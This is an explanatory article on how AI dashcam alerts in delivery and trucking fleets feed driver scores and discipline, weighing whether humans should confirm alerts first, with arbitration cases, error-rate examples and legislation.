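# Human confirmation of AI-flagged driver violations before discipline in delivery fleets

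## How a camera alert becomes a penalty

Many delivery companies mount cameras in their vans that film both the road and the driver. Software in the camera looks for phone use, missing seat belts, rolled stop signs, tailgating and inattention, and issues an alert when it detects a possible violation. The alert is false if the driver did not break the rule. Both correct and false alerts can lower a score that the company uses for discipline, which covers any penalty from a lost bonus to dismissal. People disagree about whether a person should confirm an alert by checking the evidence behind it before the penalty takes effect.

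### From a stop sign to a bonus

Jonathan Rosenblum drives part-time for a delivery service partner (DSP), one of the contractors that employ drivers to deliver Amazon's packages in Amazon-branded vans. Rosenblum wrote in Truthout in November 2026 about rolling through a stop sign one morning, soon after starting the job. That night at the delivery station, a supervisor showed Rosenblum still pictures and a video of the moment and issued a disciplinary warning. Rosenblum does not dispute the violation. Most of what happened between the violation and the supervisor's involvement needed no person.

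The device on the windshield was a Driver•i, made by the fleet-camera company Netradyne. It had four lenses, according to Vice's *Amazon’s AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn’t Make* (2021), which drew on internal Amazon documents. Amazon states in its *Ground transportation privacy policy* (2023) that the lenses cover the cab, including the passenger seat, and the view to the front, rear and both sides. According to TechSpot's *Amazon in-van surveillance under fire as videos appear on Reddit*, the cameras run all the time, record no sound and do not allow live viewing, but Rosenblum writes that supervisors can watch at any moment. Under Amazon's policy, the company or the DSP can request footage that is still on the device, which may feel to a driver much like being watched.

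A model, meaning a program that has learned from many examples of driving footage, runs on the device and analyses the whole trip, so no person reviews all the video. Samsara, a rival vendor, says an alert follows when the camera detects a posted stop sign and the vehicle's speed stays above a set figure. Netradyne's camera also rates how serious the violation is. GPS Insight's *In-Cab Alerts*, a guide from a company that resells the device, lists a rolling stop as moderate and a missed stop as severe, though Amazon's settings may differ. A few seconds after the sign, a recorded voice announces which of the two it was.

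Whether the software issues an alert depends on the rule that defines a violation and the confidence threshold for reporting one. Samsara lets each customer choose a cutoff of 5, 10 or 15 mph, so a van that passes a stop sign at 8 mph triggers an alert in a fleet with a 5 mph cutoff but not in one with a 10 mph cutoff. Amazon's 2021 definition covered any failure to come to a full stop. In *Making a Complete Stop*, Lytx tells drivers who have its cameras to reach zero speed and keep the wheels still for about three seconds. A model of this kind produces a confidence score for how strongly the footage matches the violation, and the software issues an alert only when the score is above the threshold.

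Some warnings in the cab never reach the manager. According to the resellers' guide, a driver who speeds for 20 seconds hears a voice warning, but the manager's dashboard receives an alert only if the speeding lasts 30 seconds, so the driver has ten seconds to slow down. A driver who runs a stop sign has no chance to correct the mistake, because the van is already through the intersection when the voice plays.

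The device then uploads a clip, which lasts ten seconds on Samsara's system. Under Amazon's policy, footage that isn't uploaded stays encrypted on the device until newer footage overwrites it, so the clip may soon be the only evidence left. The system also collects the driver's identity, the van's location and speed, and the type of suspected violation. The clip and this data make up the event record, which Amazon and the DSP can open through a secure portal.

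The record counts towards a score whether or not anyone opens it. As Vice described the system, Amazon gave each driver a weekly tier, from "fantastic" to "poor", and combined the drivers' results into a scorecard for the DSP. To be rated "fantastic", a DSP could have at most 50 sign and signal events per 100 trips, with each red light counting as ten stop signs. If a DSP sends out 20 vans a day for five days, it makes 100 trips, so one rolled stop sign uses a fiftieth of its weekly allowance and one red light uses a fifth. The limits for tailgating and distraction were much tighter, at about 5 events per 100 trips.

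Delivery Hub's *Change Change Change* (2025), a newsletter for DSPs, quotes an Amazon notice that raised the score needed for "fantastic" from 61 to 70 out of 100 in May 2025, and for "Fantastic Plus", the tier above it, from 76 to 85. Safety's share of the scorecard rose from 42.4% to 44.8% in October 2025. Signs and signals alone make up about a tenth of the scorecard.

Alerts can reduce pay for both the DSP and its drivers. One DSP owner told Vice that Amazon paid an extra 15 cents a package for a "fantastic" week, which comes to $3,000 at 20,000 packages. If the DSP loses that bonus, it decides how much of the loss to pass on to drivers. In a text message that Vice reproduced, an owner told drivers about watching a dozen or so clips of someone without a seat belt, then announced that anyone who showed up for any event would automatically lose their incentive. The new rule did not require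 anyone to review the footage first. Top Priority Logistics, a contractor that appears to be British, sets its drivers a target of zero alerts in its *Delivery Associate Metrics* and warns that alerts can block the "Fantastic bonus".

A stop like Rosenblum's can therefore lead to two penalties. The warning came from a supervisor who had the video available, but the mark on the scorecard, and any bonus that depended on it, did not require the supervisor's involvement.

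Netradyne builds the camera and the model, and Amazon writes the scorecard. An Amazon spokesperson told Threatpost in 2021 that an Amazon team runs the system in-house and keeps control of the data. At that time, a DSP could ask for a video but an individual driver could not. Two years later, Amazon told Vice that DSPs have access to the portal and can choose whether to share footage with their employees, so a driver may lose a bonus over a clip that only a manager has seen. It is also possible that no manager has watched the clip. Hera's *Amazon DSP Performance Tracking Software* advertises a product that turns the weekly scorecard and Netradyne files into a score for each driver, and a manager could work from those scores without opening a video.

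The DSP is formally responsible for discipline. In a letter to Senator Chris Murphy, Amazon (2024) wrote that nearly all its branded vehicles carry cameras and that DSPs hire and manage their own employees. This is accurate but incomplete, because an alert already has consequences under Amazon's scorecard before any DSP manager makes a decision. Some penalties also seem to come directly from Amazon. Rosenblum quotes a message from a DSP supervisor, shared on Reddit, warning that Amazon counts every time a working camera is off and bars drivers who reach its limit from working for any Amazon contractor.

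### UPS, trucking fleets and Domino's

Other fleets involve a person at a different point. UPS began installing cameras from the American company Lytx in its Swedish vans in 2025. A driver who spoke anonymously in Arbetet's *UPS-förare övervakas av AI som sätter poäng* (2026) said that each time the system reacts, it adds points to the driver's total. A driver with too many points counts as unsafe and has to meet the manager, who may ask why they drove as they did and can send a trainer along in the van. This review sounds fairly thorough, but it begins after the driver has already been classed as unsafe.

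Samsara's customers can keep more alerts from going to the manager. In Transport Topics' *Fleets Deploy AI to Enable In-Cab Driver Coaching*, Robert Howard, president of the freight carrier Dohrn Transfer, said his drivers "get so many nudges before it lets the company know". Samsara also has a voice agent that phones drowsy drivers and asks them to pull over, and an animated avatar that presents a weekly recap of the driver's performance.

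Motive, another vendor, also checks alerts before managers see them, but mostly with software. Its event validation engine, which dates from April 2026, runs each clip through a second set of models on Motive's servers and gives it a confidence score. Clips with high scores go straight to the manager. Those with low scores go to Motive's safety team of more than 400 people, who remove the false alerts. Motive says that over 80% of the events that pass through the engine reach managers with no human review, and that customers can opt out of human review. In an undated description, probably older because it lists fewer detectable behaviours, Motive says the team watches every clip. If that order is right, the share of clips Motive's team reviews has fallen from all of them to less than a fifth.

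Motive also sells Driver Rewards, a product that turns scores into points, leaderboards and incentives in real time. CCJ's *Motive expands workforce management solution to automate driver recognition* covered it in 2026. The company presents the product as a move away from punishment, but a driver who misses an incentive because of a false alert would see little difference.

Drivosity, whose software scores pizza drivers, has no camera. It uses GPS and motion data from an app on the driver's phone to score each trip from 0 to 100 on acceleration, braking, cornering and speed. Corrin Kearney, who delivers for a Domino's in North Texas, told Capital & Main that drivers there have to stay above 85, and that managers write up anyone below it and eventually lock them out of the Domino's system. Domino's and Drivosity did not respond to the outlet's questions. A sharp deceleration looks the same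 in this data whether the driver was careless or was avoiding a child. A reviewer would have only the score, the trip data behind it and the driver's word, with no video to check, so a rule requiring "human confirmation" would mean much less at Domino's than at Amazon.

### Software agents that coach drivers

In June 2026, Netradyne (2026) announced software agents that extend automation from detecting drivers' behaviour to following it up. These programs carry out multi-step work under policies that managers set. The coaching agent picks out the drivers who need attention and prepares a session for each, with the driver's history, top alerts and an improvement plan. After a collision, the incident response agent compiles a file that includes video, a crash reconstruction and the driver's history, and sends it to the people who handle the case. Both agents were available at launch, and Netradyne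 planned to add agents for rewards and reporting in the third quarter.

It is unclear how far this removes the manager. The press release describes coaching sessions and incident records as running "automatically". Akkarachittor (2026), in *Next-Generation Platform for Fleet Safety and Operations*, describes a more modest role in which the agent prepares and selects, but managers still hold the conversation. This is probably the better guide to what the product does, because Akkarachittor is Netradyne's product chief. Neither announcement describes an agent that issues warnings or cuts pay. Still, choosing which drivers to talk to and which alerts to show the manager is a large part of the decision. A manager who receives a finished file and a plan may not think to check whether the clips are labelled correctly.

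Coaching becomes discipline when it goes on the driver's record instead of staying between driver and manager, and fleets have good reasons to record it. Naeem Bari, president of the fleet-technology company Linxup, told Work Truck (2026) that coaching sessions create a "paper trail" for audits, insurance reviews and legal defence. He added that if a fleet documents risky behaviour and never addresses it, lawyers may argue that it knew and did nothing. In the same article, Eric Lambert, a lawyer at the transport software company Trimble, warned that fleets may lack the skilled staff to review what the AI reports. Fleets therefore have a legal reason to act on every alert but may have too few people to check them, which creates an obvious market for an agent that does the paperwork.

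### What counts as human review

Nearly every company in this business can say that it has people reviewing alerts, but companies mean quite different things by this, at least four of which matter here.

Motive's safety team is an example of labelling by the camera vendor's own staff. They watch a clip and decide whether it shows the behaviour in question, such as rolling through a stop sign. Their answers keep false alerts away from the manager and serve as training data for the next version of the model. They do not know the driver and have no say over whether the driver gets a warning or any other penalty.

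A manager watching a clip, as Rosenblum's supervisor presumably did, is better placed to answer that, because the manager can ask the driver what happened and may know that a hedge hides the intersection. But in an Amazon DSP, the manager's company earns money based on the same scorecard. This gives the manager a reason to contest false alerts with Amazon, but also to be harsh with any driver on the list.

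Some trucking companies pay an outside firm to review alerts instead. In FreightWaves' *Video review services change the game for carrier risk mitigation*, a sponsored article, the compliance company J. J. Keller describes auditors who look at all alerts, score them on a common scale, and dismiss false and minor ones before the carrier sees anything. This comes closest to independent review because the auditor has no bonus at stake. It is still not fully independent, because the carrier pays for the service and can have the scoring adjusted to its own concerns, and J. J. Keller also sells cameras.

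An appeal comes after the penalty and only if the driver asks for it. Amazon told Vice in 2021 that a team of employees manually reviews every appealed event, and Top Priority Logistics tells its drivers to appeal unfair alerts in the Driveri app. An appeal may involve a careful look at the video, perhaps more careful than in any of the other reviews. It is still not confirmation, because the driver bears the loss in the meantime and has to know about the alert to contest it.

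A check by a vendor, a manager or an outside auditor can count as confirmation if it happens before the penalty and covers the alert in question. Motive's team would meet that test only for the low-confidence alerts it reviews, because 80% or more of alerts never reach it.

### Measuring a camera's errors

How much human confirmation matters depends on how often alerts are wrong, which can be measured in several ways that are easy to confuse. Motive itself advises buyers to ask vendors how they measure precision, recall and false positives. An example with invented numbers shows why the answer matters.

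Suppose a fleet's cameras monitor 10,000 approaches to stop signs in a month, and drivers roll through 200 of them. The base rate, the share of monitored approaches that are violations, is 2%. The software issues alerts for 180 of the 200 violations, so its recall, the share of violations that produce an alert, is 90%. It also issues alerts for 98 of the 9,800 proper stops, so its false positive rate, the share of non-violations that produce an alert, is 1%.

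The software handles 9,702 proper stops correctly, but the manager sees only the 278 alerts, of which 180 are true. Precision, the share of alerts that are true violations, is therefore about 65%, and roughly one alert in three flags a driver who stopped.

The camera in this example was right on 9,882 of 10,000 approaches, so a vendor could truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate. In its June announcement, Netradyne claims "~99% alert accuracy" but doesn't say what the figure measures. If it means precision, one alert in a hundred is false and the case for checking each alert is fairly weak. If it means the share of all moments that the software classifies correctly, it is consistent with the one-in-three figure above, or a worse one.

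Precision also gets worse as drivers get better. If the same camera is used in a more careful fleet that rolls through only 100 signs in 10,000, the same recall and false positive rate produce 90 true alerts and 99 false ones, so most of the alerts are wrong. There are fewer violations to detect, but about as many correct stops that could be wrongly flagged.

Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but misses more real violations. In the first fleet, a stricter setting might cut false alerts from 98 to 20 and true ones from 180 to 140. Precision would rise to 87.5%, but recall would drop to 70%, so the system would miss 60 rolled stop signs instead of 20. Many fleets use the same alert both to warn drivers in the cab and to dock their pay, though these uses may call for different settings. A company that only warns drivers might prefer the looser setting, since a mistaken beep does little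 harm, while one that docks pay has reason to prefer the stricter setting.

### Three positions

Supporters of human confirmation think a person should check the evidence behind each alert before the driver is penalized. Supporters of automatic consequences argue that alerts should count immediately, because quick, consistent penalties make driving safer and appeals can correct mistakes. Others want alerts to go only to the driver, as a warning, and never be used for discipline. Gustaf Järsberg of the Swedish union Transport, which fought the UPS cameras, told Arbetet that the union doesn't oppose safety systems in themselves and objects mainly to the employer getting the data.

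## The case for human confirmation, and drivers penalised on wrong alerts

Supporters of human confirmation treat an alert as an accusation. They think an employer should establish that a driver ran a stop sign before taking away a bonus or a shift for it. When a score drops automatically, the driver has to show that nothing happened, and may have to do so without the video, since Amazon lets its contractors decide whether to share footage.

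In California this view led to SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which the legislature passed in 2026. It would stop employers from disciplining workers solely on the output of an automated decision system, the legal term for software whose scores or classifications assist or replace a human decision. Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, said in his office's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans". Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, objected to workplaces where "humans are fired by AI or face discipline from an algorithm".

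The federation and its allies made a fuller argument in a letter to legislators, which appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of the bill. They wrote that employers have always wanted more work for less money, but that software has given them new power, speed, scale and secrecy. They cited a survey in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions such as raises and layoffs, and a fifth of those, or about 12% of all managers surveyed, let it decide without human input. The survey covered employers in general, so it doesn't show how common the practice is in delivery fleets. The point about scale still applies to them, because a badly drawn rule in a camera affects every driver who meets the same situation, whereas a supervisor with a grudge may treat only one driver unfairly.

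Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, mostly because they thought it extended to low-risk uses and would expose small employers to costly lawsuits. They said they understood the concern about unfair discipline based solely on automated tools, and they did not defend dismissal by software alone.

A camera alert can be wrong in more ways than a time-clock entry. An employer might cite the clock as a precedent, since it already docks pay for lateness without investigating each entry, but the clock records one simple fact, which the worker sees when punching in. To issue an alert, the camera's software has to recognise an object such as a sign or a phone, work out what the driver or van was doing, and apply the company's definition of a violation. It can make a mistake at each step, and the driver may never see the clip.

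### Context the camera misses

Many of the drivers' complaints are about alerts that leave out why the van did what it did. Tailgating alerts are the clearest example. According to an internal Amazon document that Vice obtained in 2021, the camera records a following-distance event when the gap to the vehicle in front is 0.6 seconds or less. At 30 mph, that gap is about 26 feet.

Suppose a delivery van is two seconds, or 88 feet, behind the traffic when another car merges into the gap, 20 feet ahead of it. The van is now too close until its driver drops back. The camera has measured the distance correctly, but the other driver caused the problem. The definition Vice quoted makes no exception for this. Because Amazon set a low limit on tailgating events, a few such merges could use up a small contractor's weekly allowance.

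A person watching the clip would see the other car cut in. A commentary in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failure reports, makes the same point about a van creeping past a stop sign. A person will look for the reason and may notice that a bush blocks the view, but the software only checks whether the van's movements fit its rule.

This argument supports confirmation by a reviewer who has the time to look at the intersection and the authority to dismiss an alert that meets Amazon's definition of a violation when the facts don't support it. A reviewer who only applied Amazon's full-stop rule might confirm an alert against a driver who stopped a few feet past the sign, where the road became visible. Whether that driver broke the law could depend on local rules and road markings.

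Even a person watching the video can struggle to tell what a driver is holding. HRD's *Reckless conduct?* describes an Australian bus driver who lost his job in 2024, after 17 years, when ordinary CCTV appeared to show him using a phone. He maintained throughout that it was a religious diary. No alert was involved, but the same difficulty applies to cameras that detect phones, and the footage doesn't include the driver's explanation. Some supporters of confirmation therefore want the employer to hear from the driver as well as watch the clip.

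### Lost pay and responsibility for the decision

Supporters also argue that a check after the penalty comes too late, because lost pay is hard to recover. Fired drivers can sometimes recover large sums. HR Law Canada's *Purolator ordered to pay more than $200,000 in lost wages, benefits* reports that a delivery driver whom the company had fired without cause was awarded more than $210,000. Eddie Venancio, who drove a concrete truck for Cemex in California, also won back pay, but nearly a year passed between his dismissal in January 2018 and the decision. Both men had a union to bring the case. A driver who loses one week's bonus is unlikely to find a lawyer to take the case, and the time needed to contest the penalty may be worth more than the bonus.

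Winning an appeal may not bring back a driver's missed bonus either, because the DSP could still decide whether to pay it. An Amazon spokesperson told the Washington Examiner, in *Amazon’s AI cameras in delivery vehicles have some drivers crying foul*, that a DSP can appeal an event and have it removed from the company's scorecard, and that DSPs decide whether to offer drivers incentives for safe driving.

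The last part of the argument is that someone should have to answer for the decision. Netradyne, Amazon and the DSP each control part of the process, so each can blame another. Even who employs the drivers has been disputed. According to Bloomberg's *Amazon Trump Settlement Win Showed Just How Tough Delivery Drivers Have It* (2026), drivers at a DSP called Battle-Tested Strategies joined the Teamsters union in 2023, which began a years-long legal battle over whether Amazon and the DSP's owner jointly employed them.

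Confirmation would require a named person to judge the alert before the driver was penalised, though it would not settle that dispute. The driver could ask that person what the clip showed and why it justified the penalty. Many Americans seem to want human judgement in dismissals at least. In a 2023 Pew poll that The Contrarian cites, 55% opposed letting a machine decide whom to fire and 14% supported it.

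### The just-cause standard

Many union contracts allow discipline only for "just cause", a rule that labour arbitrators have long applied to accusations against workers. If the union thinks the employer lacked just cause, the two sides take the dispute to an arbitrator, a neutral person who hears the evidence and rules on it. The clause in Venancio's contract, quoted in Teamsters Joint Council 7's *Teamsters Local 287 wins Cemex driver's job back* (2019), says only that "No employee shall be discharged or suspended without just cause." Arbitrators have had to work out what just cause requires.

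Two American arbitration awards from 2026 show the usual elements. In January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026), arbitrator Patricia Vannoy upheld the dismissal of an Alsco worker who had marked invoices as settled without providing the service. Vannoy found that the worker knew the rule and the likely penalty, that the rule served a sensible business purpose, and that a "full and fair investigation" had shown the worker never visited the customer. Bloomberg Law also reported that in March arbitrator Lee Hornberger upheld a dismissal at MV Transportation over a threat against a coworker. Hornberger relied on similar points and added that the company had applied its rule fairly and proved the threat by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning it was more likely than not to have happened. Three coworkers had supported the company's account.

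The employer has to produce that proof. OHS Insider's *Employer Didn’t Have Just Cause to Fire Truck Driver* describes a long-haul driver whose employer fired him after a customer complained of abuse. He had six final warning forms on his record, but the arbitrator found that the company had no direct evidence, such as eyewitness testimony, to refute his version of events.

Even a proven violation may not justify the penalty. In March 2026, a Nova Scotia arbitrator reinstated a forklift operator who had failed to report damage to a warehouse rack, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *‘Zero tolerance’ does not mean automatic firing*. The employer had skipped the progressive discipline in its contract, which starts with small penalties and increases them if the conduct continues.

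A drug test may be the closest comparison to an alert, since it also produces a technical result that an employer can treat as conclusive. FreightWaves' *Arbitrator finds positive drug test for cocaine insufficient to prove just cause* covers a beverage wholesaler that dismissed a driver after a random test came back positive. The arbitrator held that the result did not prove just cause, and the wholesaler challenged the award in federal court.

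If a DSP with a just-cause contract suspended a driver over a tailgating alert, an arbitrator would probably ask whether the driver knew the 0.6-second limit. None of the drivers who spoke to Vice reported formal training on how the camera's events affected their scorecards, though Amazon gave DSPs four weeks of practice before the events counted. The arbitrator would also want to know whether anyone watched the clip and asked the driver about it, and whether a suspension was too harsh. The DSP would have a fairly strong case on equal treatment, since the camera applies the same limit to every driver.

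The duty to investigate is a separate requirement from the standard of proof. In the invented fleet described earlier, about 65% of alerts were true. If "more likely than not" were the only requirement, the employer could discipline every driver with an alert and be wrong in about a third of cases. The duty to investigate means the employer must look at what each driver did, instead of relying on how often the camera is right.

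Just cause protects delivery drivers only if they have a contract that provides it, and most American workers without one can lose their jobs without any such hearing. The Cemex clause also mentions only discharge and suspension, so a driver who lost a bonus might have trouble using it.

Britain and Australia give many employees a similar protection by law. A British employment tribunal usually asks whether the employer genuinely believed in the misconduct, had reasonable grounds, and investigated reasonably. A reasonable belief can be enough even if it turns out to be mistaken. In the Employment Tribunals' *Mr S Wall vs Somerset Passenger Solutions* (2026), a bus driver dismissed after a passenger's complaint objected that the company had at first downloaded only 38% of the CCTV. The company later downloaded the rest and showed him all of it at the disciplinary meeting, and his claim failed.

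### Amazon drivers and false alerts

Most public evidence of penalties for false alerts comes from a 2021 article in Motherboard, Vice's technology section. Its reporter interviewed six Amazon delivery drivers in California, Texas, Kansas, Alabama and Oklahoma, as well as the owner of an Amazon delivery service partner (DSP) in Washington.

A driver in Los Angeles, whom Vice calls Derek, said the camera issued a "maintain safe distance" alert whenever a car cut him off, which happened every time he had to turn right. These events went into the weekly evaluation that determined his bonus. He did not describe anyone checking them first, and said he had tried to contest events with Amazon without success.

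Jamie Gomez, a former driver in Sugar Land, Texas, said the camera detected events that never happened. These false detections lowered the score his DSP used to award prizes such as rain jackets, and Gomez said he stopped winning them after the cameras arrived. This modest loss is the clearest one to an individual driver in the article.

The driver in Oklahoma complained mainly about stop signs. He said the camera mistook yield signs for stop signs, flagged drivers who stopped past a sign to see around a bush, and had reported a stop sign on a dirt road that had none. At his company, each flagged event led to a phone call and a scolding. He said managers wouldn't take up an appeal "unless you have clear evidence already". The video was the obvious evidence, but drivers could not request it at the time.

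A former driver in Mobile, Alabama, described getting tailgating alerts after other cars cut in, and distraction alerts for turning to check a mirror before changing lanes. Vice does not report what consequences these alerts had for the driver. If the account is accurate, the camera flagged mirror checks that driving instructors teach.

The DSP owner in Washington said lower scores cost DSPs hundreds of dollars a week, but contesting events was futile because there were so many, each took work to review, and Amazon was unlikely to overturn them. Four drivers agreed that appeals were impossible in most circumstances. Vice reported no successful appeals and no driver dismissals.

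Amazon disputed much of this. Spokesperson Alexandra Miller said the manual review of appeals kept errors from affecting drivers or DSPs. She also said Amazon trained each DSP on the technology, though the Washington owner said he had received no training. Miller told the Washington Examiner that some of the coverage was "misleading" and that a driver's base pay would never change, though drivers "who exhibit unsafe behavior may see a change in DSP incentives". Here Miller assumed the behaviour was unsafe, which the drivers denied. Netradyne did not reply to the Examiner's questions.

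*Amazon driver breaks down the A.I. system watching workers for safety violations* (Royle, 2023), an article in Fortune, reports another case from a TikTok video by Amber Girts, who drove for Amazon. Girts said the camera once recorded a colleague as distracted by a phone when he was scratching his beard. She said "They disputed it", but not whether they won, who examined the clip or whether he lost any money. Because the story is second-hand and lacks these details, it is better evidence of how such a mistake could happen than of how it affected him.

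Girts also said that drinking coffee while driving counted as a distraction. That complaint concerns the rule more than the camera, and human confirmation would do little to help a driver who really was drinking coffee. Amazon told Fortune that the technology helps keep drivers and communities safe and that claims of any other purpose are incorrect. Sources at the company said Amazon encourages drivers to stay hydrated.

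### Dismissals that went to a tribunal or arbitrator

Dismissals leave a fuller record, because the employer has to explain its decision to an outsider. The most detailed recent case about an in-cab alert comes from Bengalla's open-cut coal mine in New South Wales, where Katrina Saunders had worked for 19 years and drove water trucks and haul trucks. According to Gaby Grammeno's account on the Australian site My Business, the trucks had an infrared camera system to detect fatigue and distraction. The company reviewed the system's footage and accused Saunders of using her phone ten times between January and June 2024.

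The footage showed Saunders looking down at the passenger seat for long periods, with flashes of light on her face, but no phone was visible. She suggested that she might have been getting food from her bag or looking out of the window. The company re-enacted these explanations, concluded that they could not produce the same images, and dismissed her. It later hired an expert, who found that the flashes matched an iPhone's Face ID and could identify no plausible alternative.

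Australia's Fair Work Commission, the tribunal that hears unfair dismissal claims, upheld the decision in March 2025. According to FairWork Mate (2025), a site that summarises its rulings, the Commission applied a standard that requires strong evidence for serious accusations, and also found that the company had treated Saunders fairly.

Bengalla had used the same method in an earlier case and cleared another worker. It had accused him of phone use, but a re-enactment supported his explanation that he was using an e-reader while the truck was parked. This is good evidence for confirmation, since a careful investigation saved a worker from discipline over a mistake. But such an investigation is much more work than watching a ten-second clip, and few delivery companies would do it when only a bonus is at stake.

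In a simpler Canadian case, Sysco, a food distributor, dismissed a truck driver in British Columbia in June 2025 for running a stop sign the month before. HRD's *Safety trumps progressive discipline as arbitrator upholds firing for safety violation* says cameras in the truck recorded him but does not say whether software issued an alert. The driver first insisted that he always stopped, but after seeing the video he accepted that he couldn't deny running the sign. He already had a final warning and a two-day suspension for a similar offence and speeding, and the arbitrator upheld the dismissal. Showing him the video settled whether he had stopped, which made the company's case much easier to defend.

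In Alberta, the coach company Red Arrow dismissed a driver after reviewing dashboard video that showed him using a phone at a red light. He admitted this but said the tablet for logging his status was missing and he had forgotten to update his phone before leaving. An arbitrator upheld the dismissal in 2024. Lawyer Dylan Snowdon said in Canadian HR Reporter's *Firing upheld* that it was unclear whether the company had let the driver explain this during its investigation. A reviewer can correctly confirm a violation from video without asking the driver why it happened.

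Coaching can also end in dismissal. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario worker fired for refusal to participate in safety coaching process* describes a Waste Management driver in Hamilton, employed there since 1997. The company's trucks had carried road-facing and driver-facing cameras since 2018. The arbitrator upheld his dismissal for refusing to take full part in coaching and for insubordination towards managers, so the ruling doesn't establish whether any particular alert was right.

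Two Australian dismissal cases involved cameras, but neither was about a camera that misread someone's driving. The first driver won a dispute over alleged tampering. According to Cooper Grace Ward's *Driver accused of tampering with driver-facing camera was unfairly dismissed* (2017), the Fair Work Commission found in 2017 that K & S Freighters had relied on circumstantial evidence when it dismissed the driver for allegedly spraying something on the lens. Mike Toten describes a second driver, whose employer fired him in a two-minute meeting in a car park, partly for covering a fatigue camera while he used mouthwash. The Commission found that covering the camera was a valid reason for dismissal, since he should have stopped the truck to rinse his mouth.

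One ruling did consider a system in which people checked alerts before managers saw them. Coach Canada, a bus company in Montreal, used Samsara cameras whose software picked out clips of two to ten seconds. Samsara's staff checked the clips and sent confirmed incidents to management. Canadian HR Reporter's *Quebec court draws hard line between legal and illegal employee monitoring* says that arbitrator Francine Lamy accepted this part of the system in August 2025, citing the company's duty to carry passengers safely. Lamy ordered the company to stop live-streaming drivers and browsing footage when there had been no incident, among other practices. Fasken's *AI-enabled Monitoring Systems in Vehicles* (2025) adds that each affected driver received $100. The union brought the case over privacy and dignity rather than a wrongful penalty, so Lamy did not have to decide whether an employer could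 discipline drivers without the human check.

### Errors by other automated systems

The best-known case of a delivery driver losing work to software did not involve a camera. Stephen Normandin delivered packages in Phoenix for Amazon Flex, an app-based programme for independent drivers who use their own cars, and had good ratings for almost four years. In August 2020, according to The Contrarian, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, Amazon began sending him before dawn to locked apartment complexes and to delivery lockers that would not open. He spent 30 minutes on the phone with support trying to solve these problems, and his ratings fell.

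Weeks later he received a dismissal letter that cited his efficiency scores. The Contrarian says the software made the decision without his manager's involvement, and doesn't mention that it was ever reversed. *When Algorithms Manage Humans*, a summary of the same Bloomberg investigation, says other Flex drivers also complained of unjust ratings and dismissal without warning.

Normandin's case supports the general argument for having a person check before a dismissal. A manager who looked into the late deliveries could have discovered the locked gates. The case is not evidence about cameras, since the system seems to have recorded the delays correctly and then counted them against him. The complaint about tailgating alerts after another car cuts in is similar, but a reviewer would need quite different evidence to assess it.

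Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats in Britain, temporarily lost access to his account in 2021 after failing the app's face checks. He brought a discrimination claim with support from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, and Uber settled it in 2024, so no tribunal ruled on the software. Uber denied that automated face verification caused him to lose access and said its process included human review. His case concerns face recognition, which is a separate problem from detecting bad driving.

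### Few proven dismissals, and a biased sample

None of these cases shows a driver dismissed because of a camera alert that proved false. Amazon drivers attributed lost bonuses, prizes and scores to false alerts. The Saunders, Sysco and Red Arrow dismissals relied on in-cab video and were upheld on review, but only the Saunders case clearly involved automatic detection. Normandin and Manjang lost their work or access to it through other kinds of software.

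Drivers may still be wrongly dismissed over false alerts. Fortune, citing The Information, reports that Amazon drivers could lose their jobs if they have too many safety violations, and a driver with several false alerts might be dismissed sooner. Non-union drivers in the United States who lost their jobs this way would often have no tribunal to go to, so there might be no ruling to find.

Press reports probably exaggerate how common false alerts are, because reporters look for people with a grievance and drivers whose cameras work well have little reason to contact them. Vice spoke to six drivers when about 115,000 worked for Amazon's American contractors. Most of the drivers it quotes were anonymous, and the article does not describe the reporter watching the disputed clips. The drivers may have been right, but six interviews are too few to estimate how often alerts are wrong.

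Repetition can also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because four of the sources offer largely the same evidence. The committee's analysis of SB 947 mentions a company whose van cameras penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, and cites the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. The details closely match those in Vice's article. The Washington Examiner quoted the same Los Angeles driver as Vice, and the AI Incident Database holds a copy of Vice's article.

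The rulings have a different bias. Arbitrators and tribunals see dismissals much more often than lost bonuses. An employer that watches the clip and finds a mistake may drop the matter before it becomes a case, and one that expects to lose may settle. The upheld dismissals therefore can't show that alerts are usually right. In the three that were based on video, the employer had reviewed the footage, which is roughly what supporters of confirmation want in every case.

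Amazon's appeal records would be more useful than further anecdotes. If its employees review every appealed event, Amazon should be able to report how many they overturn. That figure would still leave out false alerts that drivers never learned about or thought too minor to contest.

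## The case for automatic consequences, and the safety record of cameras

The case for letting alerts count toward discipline immediately starts with the danger of the driving they report. A driver who reads texts at the wheel on Monday could hit a cyclist on Tuesday, before the fleet has done anything about the habit, because the clip is still waiting for a manager to review it. Hardly anyone argues publicly that software should punish drivers by itself, so the case here draws on what fleets, vendors and business groups say about speed, fairness, privacy and cost.

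### Speed, consistency and privacy

Robert Howard of the freight carrier Dohrn Transfer told Transport Topics that the newest camera systems stand out for how quickly they intervene. Dohrn had 15% fewer accidents in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The drop is weak evidence that the cameras prevent accidents, since a milder winter could also have caused it, and Dohrn may already have had the cameras for part of the earlier quarter.

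Delay can also weaken coaching. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Effectiveness of In-Cab Coaching for Trucking Fleets* (2022) describes a Virginia Tech study of seven fleets, covering 354 drivers and 3.8 million miles, in which coaching worked better within a week of the event. A manager could confirm an alert the next morning and still coach the driver within a week, but not if confirmation took two weeks.

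Software also applies the same rule to everyone, whereas a manager may go easy on a friend. Supervisors vary in how consistently they coach drivers. Bell, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors*, ran a trial in which supervisors were supposed to coach every driver with a serious clip. At six sites, every such driver got at least one session, but at another site only 52% did. The researchers do not say whether favouritism or a heavy workload explains the gap.

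Human confirmation could make discipline less consistent, because a manager who can dismiss alerts could do so for some drivers and not others. A fleet could limit the problem by recording the reason for each dismissed alert. Automatic penalties are also inconsistent at Amazon, where each delivery service partner (DSP) decides what happens to its drivers who score poorly.

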